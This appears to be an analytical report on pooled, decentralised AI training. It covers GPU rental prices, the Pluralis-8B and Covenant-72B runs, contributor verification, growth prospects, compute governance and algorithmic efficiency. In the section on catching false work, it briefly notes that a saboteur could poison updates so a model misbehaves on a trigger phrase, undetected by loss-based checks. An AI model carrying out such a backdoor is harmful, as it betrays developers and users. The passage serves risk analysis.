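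0G Labs (2026) says it set an earlier record in July 2025 by training a 107-billion-parameter model over connections of 1 gigabit per second. The company made this claim in its own announcement, to dispute the attention that Covenant-72B was getting. It began training the model again in public in March 2026 and promised to release the result, but it does not seem to have released a finished model.

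The most ambitious plan is to train a model with a trillion parameters. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the network behind Covenant-72B intends to do this, even though Covenant AI has left. If the model used all of its parameters for every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Charles and colleagues used, training would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 250 times as much as Covenant-72B.

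## What pooled GPUs cost and how reliable they are

A developer that wants to replace a cluster with a pooled network has to pay for the GPUs and keep the training run going when some of them drop out. It can rent GPUs from many small owners through marketplaces such as Vast.ai, Akash and io.net. Akash and io.net use their own crypto tokens. Renting a GPU for an hour on these marketplaces is usually much cheaper than on a large cloud, but a pooled GPU gets less done in that hour.

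### Hourly prices for the same chip

The H100 is the easiest chip to compare on price because so many providers rent it. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) has the broadest price list. It appeared on Akash's own website, so its comments on competitors need some caution, but *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) gives the same on-demand prices for AWS and Google. CloudZero lists CoreWeave's rates. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, covers blocks of AWS capacity that customers pay for in advance. The io.net price comes from its own guide, *H100 GPU Cloud* (2026).

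| Provider | Type | Dollars per H100-hour | Terms and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Hyperscaler | 11.06 | On demand, 8 GPUs; September 2026 |
| AWS | Hyperscaler | 6.88 | On demand; September 2026 |
| AWS | Hyperscaler | 5.97 | Prepaid block; October 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | 6.16 | On demand, 8 GPUs; 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | 2.46 | Interruptible, 8 GPUs; 2026 |
| Akash | Token-based marketplace | 2.73 (bids from 2.04 to 3.16) | No fixed term; November 2026 |
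| io.net | Token-based marketplace | 2.10 to 3.50 | No minimum commitment; April 2026 |
| Vast.ai | Marketplace | 1.73 and up | Interruptible; September 2026 |

Narahari claims that marketplaces and specialised clouds are often at least 50% cheaper than hyperscalers. This is true of list prices, since Akash costs 60% less than AWS on demand. But Akash is only 19% below the median of $3.39 that the price tracker GetDeploying found across 53 providers. It is also more expensive than the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis reported in March for a one-year contract. Contract prices may have risen since then, as the median on-demand price rose by about 10% in the three months to September.

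SemiAnalysis also publishes a price index, which for the H100 combines market prices with a survey of contracts, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Narahari quotes the index's on-demand figure for April 2026 as about $2.82, close to Akash's price in November. A developer that pays a hyperscaler's list price could therefore save a lot on a marketplace, but one with a long contract probably could not.

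Narahari also argues that Akash offers prices near those of interruptible machines without the risk of interruption, but gives no uptime figures to support this.

### From price to the cost of useful work

An hourly price buys a chip's peak speed, but a training run uses only part of it. Dividing the price by utilisation gives the cost of the work that reaches the model:

cost of an hour of useful work at full speed = hourly price ÷ utilisation

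Suppose a cluster of H100s costs $2.35 an hour per chip and achieves 35% utilisation. The work one chip could do in an hour at full utilisation then costs $6.71. If pooled H100s cost $2.73 an hour per chip and achieve 22% utilisation, the same work costs about $12.40.

A pool saves money only if its useful work costs less than the cluster's, which is the case when:

pool price ÷ cluster price < pool utilisation ÷ cluster utilisation

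The best measurement of the right-hand side comes from Pluralis-8B, the 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on pooled consumer GPUs. Avraham and colleagues found that for each unit of peak speed, their network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A pool with that efficiency has to cost less than 63% of the cluster's price per unit of peak speed:

| Cluster the developer would otherwise use | Cluster price | Pool has to cost less than |
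|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, on demand | $11.06 | $6.97 |
| AWS, on demand | $6.88 | $4.33 |
| CoreWeave, on demand | $6.16 | $3.88 |
| AWS, prepaid block | $5.97 | $3.76 |
| CoreWeave, interruptible | $2.46 | $1.55 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $1.48 |

Akash's GPUs at $2.73 would be cheaper than any of the first four, but neither they nor Vast.ai's at $1.73 would be cheaper than either of the last two.

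The same test applies to slower cards. An L40S, one of the most common cards in the Pluralis-8B network, has a peak speed of 362 trillion FLOP per second, or 37% of an H100's. It would have to cost less than $0.54 an hour to save money compared with the one-year contract.

Many developers that lost access to clusters could afford to use pooled GPUs instead, although these cost more. At $2.73 an hour and 63% efficiency, a developer would pay $4.33 for the work that an H100 in a cluster does in an hour. That is 1.8 times the one-year contract price but less than AWS charges on demand.

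The 63% figure measures speed, not the quality of the resulting model. Pools that use DiLoCo lose less speed but more quality. In the Covenant-72B run, the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, but training across eight sites takes about 1.5 times as much compute to get an equally good model. Dividing 94.5% by 1.5 happens to give 63% again. With the naive sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites, the figure would fall to 16%, and a pool would be cheaper than the one-year contract only if its GPUs cost less than about $0.37 an hour each.

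### Data transfer, operator machines and tokens

Some clouds charge for data that leaves their data centres. Keenable's *Cheap H100 compute can become expensive once data leaves the cloud*, an automated survey of 11 providers, found fees between zero and $0.12 per gigabyte. This can matter a lot when a network splits the model's layers between machines. In Pluralis-8B, each machine in the middle of the model processed about 2.8 pieces of text per second and sent out two results of 6.7 megabits for each piece, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass:

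2.8 × 2 × 6.7 ≈ 37 megabits per second, or 17 gigabytes an hour

At $0.12 per gigabyte, this would cost about $2 an hour for every GPU, which may be more than the GPU itself costs. The methods that exchange updates only about every 20 minutes are much cheaper. A participant in Covenant-72B uploaded about 2 gigabytes three times an hour for eight GPUs, which would cost at most $0.09 per GPU-hour. Owners with an ordinary home connection usually pay nothing extra, but few homes have links that fast.

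The operator also needs machines of its own and storage for checkpoints. Pluralis saved a checkpoint every 500 steps so that new participants could download the current state. It needed 745 coordinating programs, which run without GPUs, to keep the network busy. Avraham and colleagues don't report what any of this cost.

Paying contributors in tokens can hide part of the price of pooled compute. The Covenant-72B training run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in tokens according to how useful their work is. The developer can get compute for less than it costs to provide, while buyers of the token cover the difference. If the token loses value, contributors have less reason to stay, so a developer planning to rely on such a network for years would have to budget for the full cost of the GPUs.

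### How often machines drop out

Clusters fail too. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B, cited by Avraham and colleagues, used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs or memory caused most of them. Because the chips synchronize after every step, one failure can stop the whole run. Cluster operators deal with this by saving checkpoints often, keeping spare machines and restarting automatically.

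Meta's rate is one interruption for every 2,100 days of GPU time. In the Pluralis-8B run, outside machines left 607 times in about five weeks, with around 60 connected at any moment, so a machine stayed for about three and a half days on average. Machines therefore left at about 600 times Meta's interruption rate. The comparison is rough, because many owners probably left on purpose and the same machine could leave several times. But a pool of 16,384 GPUs with the same departure rate would lose one every 18 seconds. Restarting from a checkpoint after each departure would not work, so the run would have to continue without the missing machine.

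### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis, the company behind the run, trained the model on 500 billion tokens from 14 May to 23 June 2026. It used only its own machines for the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps, then opened the run to anyone with a suitable GPU, a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. It excluded nearly all data-centre GPUs to make the test harder.

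In total, 330 outside machines belonging to 176 operators took part, with 669 joins and 607 departures. Pluralis let in at most about 60 machines at a time. Demand exceeded that limit. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, only 208 got in, and successful applicants typically waited about six hours.

The network split the model's layers into seven stages and usually kept copies of each stage on 8 to 16 machines. A coordinating program sent each piece of text to one available machine per stage, giving more work to faster machines and skipping any that didn't respond. Machines with the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps while training continued.

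Training speed held steady at about 170,000 tokens per second even though machines constantly joined and left. It dropped noticeably only twice, once when one stage lost many machines and once when too few coordinating programs were running. Around step 40,000, a large group of machines left at once and the model's loss rose. The loss came back down within a few thousand steps, or a day or more at about 50 seconds per step.

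To achieve this reliability, Pluralis kept more machines in the five middle stages than it needed, so that departures would not slow the run. Utilisation in those stages was 19 to 22%, compared with 36 to 39% in the first and last stages, which ran entirely on Pluralis's own machines. Before a new participant's work counted, its machine also had to spend 400 steps receiving averaged parameters and another 100 warming up. This took about seven hours, which is 8% of the time for a machine that stays three and a half days.

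Network delay mattered more than bandwidth. Machines with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer pieces of text than those with the shortest, while bandwidth above the minimum made no difference. Some of the gap between machines with long and short delays was due to hardware, because those with short delays also tended to have better GPUs.

In separate tests on a model with about a billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues made some machines fail to deliver their parameters for averaging, to see how many failures training could tolerate. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines took part in each round, and recovered once the faulty ones were gone. This threshold comes from a single small test, so it may differ for larger models. In the 8.6-billion-parameter run, the averaging machines usually received 99 to 100% of what they expected. Any machine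 that failed two of its last three rounds had to shut itself down.

The model that Avraham and colleagues trained in a cluster for comparison did slightly better, but it was trained for less than half as many steps. It also used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison measures the harm done by unreliable machines but not the harm done by these shortcuts.

The whole network had about the same peak speed as 40 H100s, which would fit in five servers. Running as efficiently as the cluster baseline, those servers could have processed the same text in about 22 days, for roughly $50,000 at the one-year contract price.

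### What stayed central

Outsiders could join the run, but Pluralis supplied much of the computing power. Its 24 machines in the first and last stages provided 30% of the network's peak speed, and it also kept four machines in each middle stage. If those were as fast as its others, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the total computing power.

Pluralis also did all the averaging on its own machines, because a contributor that left mid-round would have spoiled part of the result for everyone. Its admission server decided who could join and which stage they worked on, and issued credentials that expired unless the server renewed them. Checkpoints were in commercial cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised and needed particular Pluralis machines, although they want later versions to work without those machines.

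A government could therefore have stopped this run by acting against one company. Stopping it would be harder if contributors could take over averaging and admitting new machines, but the network would then depend on less reliable participants for its most sensitive tasks. The tests with deliberate failures suggest that the network could survive losing some of the averaging machines for a round or two. Nobody has shown that a large model can be trained without a stable core of machines.

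### Catching false or lazy work

When contributors earn tokens for their work, some will try to earn them without doing any. Others may send bad updates by mistake or to sabotage the model. Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first tested on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A separate participant called a validator tests whether an update improves the model:

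score = L(θ) − L(θ − β × Δ)

L is the loss on a small random sample of text, θ is the current model, Δ is the contributor's update, and β is a small number that limits how much of the update the validator applies. A positive score means the update helped.

Testing every contributor in every round would take a lot of computation, so in the first run the validators tested five per round. Raw scores also vary widely between rounds. Gauntlet therefore ranks the contributors tested in each round and uses the ranking to update their long-term ratings, much as chess ratings change after a tournament.

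A contributor could still copy someone else's update, or register twice and submit the same work under both names. To catch this, Gauntlet gives each contributor its own text to train on. An honest update should improve the model more on that text than on random text, but a copied one should not. Over many rounds, a copier's average result stays near zero. Gauntlet multiplies this average by the rating, so the copier earns little even if the submitted updates are good.

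Quicker checks cover many more contributors. They test whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the contributor's copy of the model matches the validator's. Each failure cuts the contributor's score by a quarter, so five in a row leave 24% of the original score.

Rewards grow with the square of a contributor's lead over the lowest score, so someone twice as far ahead earns four times as much. This encourages a person with ten GPUs to combine them into one strong participant instead of registering ten weak ones.

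In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, but Gauntlet used updates from only 16.9 of them, according to Lidin and colleagues. Some of the rest failed a check or did poor work, and others were reserves in case someone dropped out. A developer that had to pay for every update, including the 31% that went unused, would need a lower price to break even. For a DiLoCo pool with eight sites, the break-even price would fall from the 63% above to about 44%, or roughly a dollar per H100-hour if the comparison is the one-year contract.

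Lidin and colleagues point out two weaknesses in Gauntlet. Some harmful behaviour may go undetected, and a contributor with a good record can do damage with one bad update before its score falls. Rescaling the updates limits this damage by preventing any single contributor from dominating the average. Undetected harmful behaviour is harder to address. A saboteur could send updates that improve the model on ordinary text while also training it to misbehave when a particular phrase appears, which a test based on average loss would probably not detect.

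Contributors also have to trust the validators. Several validators can share the scoring, and each stakes tokens that it can lose for cheating. But in the first version of Gauntlet, the validator with the most tokens staked chose which updates to use and provided the official checkpoints. *PoGO* (2025), which proposes cryptographic checks on training, warns that groups of dishonest participants could inflate each other's scores under Bittensor's general method, in which participants rate each other. Gauntlet is less exposed to this because it tests the updates directly, though validators could still collude.

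Pluralis relied more on controlling which machines could join. Its admission server checked that each machine was running an unmodified copy of the software, and could later exclude one that misbehaved. This takes less computation than testing updates, but someone with full control over a machine might be able to pass the check with modified software. Neither system has faced a determined, well-funded attacker in a published test at this scale.

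### Serving users and protecting data

A pool that trains a model well may be slow at answering users with it. In training, the GPUs can work on other pieces of text while data travels between machines. When answering a user, the model has to write its answer one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every stage before the next can start. The median network delay of Pluralis-8B's contributors was 28 milliseconds. With that delay at each of seven stages, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than three minutes, not counting calculation time.

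This problem doesn't arise if the whole model fits on one machine, because each machine can answer requests alone. Pools are therefore better suited to serving small models than large ones. Churn also affects users more directly in serving than in training, because a training run can lose a few hours and continue, but someone waiting for an answer notices at once if a machine disappears. Narahari recommends interruptible GPUs for training with regular checkpoints, and on-demand or reserved ones for services that have to respond quickly.

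Confidential data is an even bigger obstacle. Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B were trained mostly on public web text, so it did not matter who saw it. But users' questions, medical records and a company's source code need to stay private. Encrypting them on the way to a GPU isn't enough, because the GPU normally has to decrypt them to work on them, and its owner controls the machine. Hyperscalers can offer security certifications and guarantees about where data stays, which a bank or hospital may need. A developer with a few chips of its own could keep confidential work on those and use the pool for training on public text.

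The developer may also want to keep the model itself secret. With DiLoCo or SparseLoCo, every participant gets a full copy, which is fine if the developer plans to publish the model but not if it plans to sell access. Splitting the model's layers between machines helps, but a participant could leave and rejoin repeatedly until it had collected every part.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes a defence against this. Neighbouring stages regularly change their parameters in ways that cancel out, so the model behaves the same but parts collected at different times no longer fit together. In tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, changing the parameters every 30 seconds slowed answers by 3% and used 10% more GPU memory. Repairing a mismatched set of parts by further training took at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch.

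This protects the model from contributors, but not necessarily from the operator. In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis had machines in every stage and stored the checkpoints, so it could have put the whole model together. The protection also doesn't hide users' questions from the machines that process them.

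## How large pooled networks could become

The largest pooled run with published details, Covenant-72B, had about as much computing power at any one time as 360 H100s. That is far too little to replace a leading developer's cluster, so pooling's value as a fallback depends on how much these networks can grow. In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that pooled networks are unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade.

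### The catch-up calculation

Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network, the largest active one it had found, performed 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. It estimated that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could perform 3 × 10^20, about 300 times as much. Pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training runs grew about 5-fold a year. If both trends held, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

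On those trends the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year, so:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(4)

A 300-fold gap would take 4.1 years to close. A figure of five and a half years requires a gap of about 2,000-fold, so Epoch AI probably compared the total compute used in finished training runs instead of the speeds of the machines. Nous Research's Consilience took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP and Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26, a 1,700-fold gap that would take 5.4 years to close.

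Epoch AI's estimate of the network's speed also looks too high. Lidin and colleagues report that each participant processed 30 batches of about 393,000 tokens in each 21-minute round. With 16.9 participants on average, the 6-FLOP rule gives about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, a thirteenth of Epoch AI's figure. Even at 100% utilisation, 20 participants with eight B200s each could have reached only 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The Atlanta site was therefore probably thousands of times faster than the network.

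### What changed in 2026

The gap to the frontier has grown since then. In Epoch AI's records, the largest site had 370,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, about 1,000 times as many as the Covenant-72B network. Colossus 2 is projected to have 1.1 million in July 2026, about 3,000 times as many as the Covenant-72B network.

These ratios are rough, because a training run may use only part of a data centre or combine several. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes the first possibility, since a data centre can run many jobs at once. Epoch AI calculated in late 2025 that the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held, nearly 7,000 times as many as Covenant-72B had.

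Growth in pooled training seems to have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect finished about 15 months earlier. That is growth by a factor of 5.3 a year, hardly faster than the growth in frontier training compute. Two runs are not enough to establish a trend, but no larger pooled run appears to have followed by November 2026.

The factor of 20 also depends on how small the early runs were. If pooled runs grew 600,000-fold to reach 6 × 10^23 FLOP at most, the early ones took no more than about 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in an hour or two. Multiplying a project of that size by 20 is much easier than multiplying one that already uses hundreds of the best chips.

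The result of the calculation depends heavily on these inputs:

| Comparison | Gap | Pooled growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimates of speed | 300 | 20 | 5 | 4.1 |
| Consilience and Grok 4, in FLOP | 1,700 | 20 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Covenant-72B's chips and Colossus 2 | 3,000 | 20 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Same, with the growth rate of the largest site | 3,000 | 20 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
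| Same, with pooled growth halved | 3,000 | 10 | 5 | 11.6 |
| Same, with pooled growth since INTELLECT-1 | 3,000 | 5.3 | 5 | More than 100 |

Disputes between participants can also slow a network's growth. Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network it had used, a month after announcing its model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network in practice and of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's projects. Steeves did not address the accusations directly. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours, which reduced the value of contributors' earnings.

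Steeves and others then used the same part of Bittensor for a different kind of project. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition in which contributors each took the best model so far, trained it further on their own, and submitted their improved versions. This avoids the problem of slow links, but each improvement can use only as much compute as one contributor has. The winning model, with 8.6 billion parameters, has a reported MMLU score of 75.3%, compared with Covenant-72B's 67.1%, but nobody has independently reproduced the score, and the total compute is unknown.

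In April, the network was planning a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz. Training it at the speed of the Covenant-72B run would take more than 50 years.

### Where the computing power could come from

Epoch AI judged how large pooled networks could grow by comparing them with the world's stock of AI chips, the volunteer project Folding@home, and the money invested in Bitcoin mining.

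The stock of AI chips is by far the largest of these. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest data centre at the time had less than 2% of them. A network that pooled a few percent of the world's chips while they were idle could therefore match a frontier site.

But the owners have better uses for most of these chips. Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, and they can use spare capacity themselves or rent it to ordinary customers. Other owners had about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. A pool would have needed 8% of those running full time to match the largest site at the time, and many were already committed under long contracts. On-demand GPUs had sold out by early 2026, so probably few chips good enough for training were idle for long.

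The count leaves out gaming cards, which pools such as Pluralis-8B can use. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues called for a precise estimate of how much computing power consumer GPUs could provide.

Research institutions might also contribute chips for reasons other than money. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) describes two trials of joint training across four sites. In one, a government-backed Indian project and Monash University in Australia trained together while each kept its data local. Tapestry aims to help countries develop models for their own languages while keeping control of their data. A private developer that had lost its cloud provider could not count on the same support.

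Folding@home is the best evidence of how many people will lend their machines for free. It simulates how proteins move, which helps researchers look for drugs, and it reached its peak in 2020 when people joined to support Covid-19 research. Its peak speed of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second exceeded that of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. At that speed, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

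Kryś and colleagues report that Folding@home at its peak had 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, which together were only about as fast as 2,500 H100s. They also warn that this speed doesn't carry over directly to AI, which involves a very different kind of calculation. If training used only a fifth of the peak speed, a 100-day run would reach about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, similar to DeepSeek-R1's training run.

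Volunteers also had reasons to join Folding@home that might not apply to AI training. They were helping medical research in an emergency, and participation fell sharply afterwards. Taking part was easy because each computer could work on a separate piece of a simulation at its own pace, without a fast connection or a server full of expensive GPUs. A public project to build a free model might attract some of the same people, but they would have little reason to donate electricity to a company that wanted to sell the result.

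Bitcoin shows how much people will invest when a network pays them. Miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the network gives new coins to whoever finds a solution. Epoch AI estimated the investment at about $28 billion by multiplying the combined speed of all the machines by one mining company's cost per unit of capacity. It considered this roughly enough to build a one-gigawatt AI data centre. At its later estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the same money would pay for only about 640 megawatts, less than two thirds of New Carlisle's capacity.

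Bitcoin mining machines are useless for AI because their chips can do only one kind of calculation. Miners have buildings and power connections that GPUs could use, but some have rented these to AI companies, which offer long contracts. Investors would need to expect a similar return from a pool. Bitcoin issues about 450 new coins a day, worth some $16 billion a year at $100,000 each, which is far more than any training network earns.

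Epoch AI concluded from Folding@home and Bitcoin that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. With longer training times as well, runs could become 50 to 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI therefore thinks fast growth could last three to six years, but runs growing 20-fold a year would reach those sizes in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Growth would have to slow to about fourfold a year to last three to six years, and pooled runs would then fall further behind the frontier.

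### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin also provides a test of what happens when a government bans participation in a distributed network. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks where miners operate, estimated that China had 46% of the world's mining capacity in April 2021. In May, China's State Council called for a crackdown on mining, and within weeks provinces began ordering mines to close.

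The world's capacity fell by about half, from roughly 180 quintillion guesses per second in May to 90 quintillion in early July. It returned to its May level five months later, around December.

Much of the recovery happened abroad. The American share of mining rose from 17% to 38% between April 2021 and January 2022. Kazakhstan's share more than doubled to 18% by August 2021, then fell as electricity ran short and the authorities began cutting miners off.

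Mining also continued in China. The Cambridge estimate for China fell to zero in July and August but rose to 22% in September, and it was still 21% in January. The centre locates miners by their internet addresses, and it thinks many Chinese miners hid their location over the summer. If the January estimate is right, China had about half as much mining capacity as before the ban.

The ban thus removed a large amount of capacity for several months but didn't stop the network, and didn't entirely stop mining even in China. A single country that banned pooled training could expect some contributors to move abroad and others to carry on illegally. But several differences would make it harder for AI training to recover:

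- Bitcoin miners work independently and exchange very little data, so a machine can resume work wherever it has electricity and an internet connection. Machines that train a model together depend much more on their links and on each other.
- Bitcoin automatically makes its puzzle easier when miners leave. In July 2021 it lowered the difficulty by 28%, so the remaining miners earned more coins for the same work. A training run that loses half its computing power takes about twice as long.
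- No international export controls stopped miners from shipping their machines to Texas or Kazakhstan. American rules already restrict the movement of advanced AI chips between foreign countries.
- Bitcoin had no company whose closure would have ended it. The main pooled training runs so far have depended on particular companies.

Other governments were also willing to accept miners. If most countries with large data centres enforced a ban together, a training network would have far fewer places to move to, and the Chinese case provides no evidence about how well it would survive that.

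### Whether pooled training weakens rules on compute

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that authorities can find the clusters that developers use for large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this assumption increasingly fragile and argues that such runs could become hard to detect within a decade. It also argues that restricting fast network equipment would probably not help, since newer methods need about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

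Kryś and colleagues worry that an authority might find a training run but have no company it could order to stop the run. No network had reached that point when they wrote in 2025, but several developers were aiming for it. They also expect pooling compute to spread advanced AI capabilities to more people.

Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider such fears overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they point out that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres for frontier training, even if they split a run across several sites. A government can watch those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers can share information about customers who rent from several of them. Large data centres and the fibre between them are also expensive and hard to build in secret. These are strong arguments against worries about companies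 linking their own sites, but they apply less to pools of thousands of small owners. Transformer adds that a shift towards reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder.

Epoch AI accepts that pooled training could limit which models can be regulated, because rules that rely on finding large data centres wouldn't cover models small enough for pools to train. Rahman's 2026 modelling study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines whether developers could use distributed training to evade regulation and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection.

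Part of this disagreement comes from comparing pooled networks with different thresholds. If a rule is meant to control only the most powerful models of the day, pooled training poses little threat as long as it stays thousands of times smaller. If a rule sets a fixed limit, as some proposals do, the gap to the frontier doesn't matter. Training Covenant-72B already used about half of the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. If pooled runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would match Grok 4's training compute in mid-2028, and if they grew 5-fold a year, they would match it in mid-2030.

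Cost could limit how large pooled networks become. At Akash's price of $2.73 per H100-hour and 22% utilisation, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $1.7 billion. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the leading start-ups in pooled training had raised around $145 million in total by 2025. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost, but a network would still need a wealthy backer or contributors willing to accept tokens of uncertain value as payment.

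Supporters of pooled training are more optimistic. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) claims that none of the major objections still holds. It mentions thousands of GPUs in the Pluralis-8B run, but Avraham and colleagues counted only 330 outside machines.

Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, is more cautious. He thinks pooled training could shift power from a few companies to larger groups if it caught up with frontier training, but notes that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. He can imagine people running pooled models on their own devices while the most powerful models stay in the cloud. Regulators could then still control the most powerful models through large data centres, but would need other ways to deal with the smaller ones.

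## How far better methods make up for lost compute

A developer that can't replace its lost chips can try to get more out of those it still has. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance several-fold each year. But rivals with more chips can use the same methods, and developers need compute to find and test them.

### What efficiency means and how researchers estimate it

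If a new training method matches an old one with a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient. Researchers multiply such gains by a developer's actual compute to get its "effective compute", so 1,000 chips with the new method are equivalent to 3,000 with the old one. Estimates of these gains usually include the effects of better training data as well as better algorithms, because researchers can rarely separate the two.

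The simplest way to estimate how quickly methods improve is to pick a level of performance and track the smallest amount of compute that anyone has used to reach it. This often leaves only a handful of models to compare. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year. The estimate also depends on the level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that better methods look unimportant if the level is easy to reach, and responsible for almost all progress if it is hard.

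*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a statistical model to many language models from 2012 to 2023, relating how well they predicted text to their size, their training data and the year. It estimates that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text.

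Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into one capability score, C, and assumed that:

C = k × ln F + b

F is the model's training compute, k is how much extra compute raises the score, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Models in one family share methods and data, so the researchers could estimate k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

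yearly saving = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the simpler method again to models from 2023 to 2025. He tracked the model trained with the least compute at each of a dozen capability levels. He estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level and about 60 a year in a weighted average.

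| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Catching up with known results | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |

Scher's range belongs to his overall guess of 20 times a year, which also takes other studies into account.

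### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from what each study measured. Scher measured how quickly developers can repeat a known result with less compute. That is usually easier than reaching the result first, because a follower knows it is possible, may have read how it works, and can train on answers from the leader's model. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on another model's answers, known as distilled models, from their 2025 estimate, while Scher included them.

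The studies also cover different stages of training. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests. The 2024 estimate doesn't include this gain. But reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which offsets part of the compute saved in training.

All of these estimates are uncertain. The sixfold estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The saving is 4 times a year if k comes from Llama 2 alone, and 20 times if it comes from Llama 3.1. Scher's results for individual levels range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. One commenter called his method unreliable, but the two disagreed less about the rate than about the evidence for it. Scher forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2 would fall 20-fold in the following year, and the commenter forecast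 13-fold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 2024 estimate with two others of 3 to 4 times a year. One of these is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other comes from the falling price of running models, so they support the 2024 estimate less than they appear to.

The catch-up rate is the most relevant for a developer that has lost compute and wants to regain its earlier capabilities, while the lower rates are a better guide for one that wants to lead.

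### How far a cut sets a developer back

Suppose some quantity grows by a factor of g each year, and a developer's compute falls by a factor of R. Growth makes up the loss after t years if g^t = R, so:

t = ln R ÷ ln g

The right growth rate, g, depends on the question. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives growth rates for frontier training runs and for chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year.

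| Question | g | Tenfold cut | Compute halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long ago did a company growing like OpenAI have this much compute? | 4 | 1.7 years | 6 months |
| How long ago were frontier training runs as small as the largest it can now do? | 5 | 1.4 years | 5 months |
| When will better methods alone restore its old performance? (low estimate) | 3 | 2.1 years | 8 months |
| The same, with Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1 year | 4 months |
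| When will the same yearly budget for chips buy as much compute as before? | 1.49 | 5.8 years | 1.7 years |

The second row assumes that the developer's largest run was at the frontier before the cut. The cheaper chips in the last row help a developer that is short of money, but not one that is barred from buying or renting chips.

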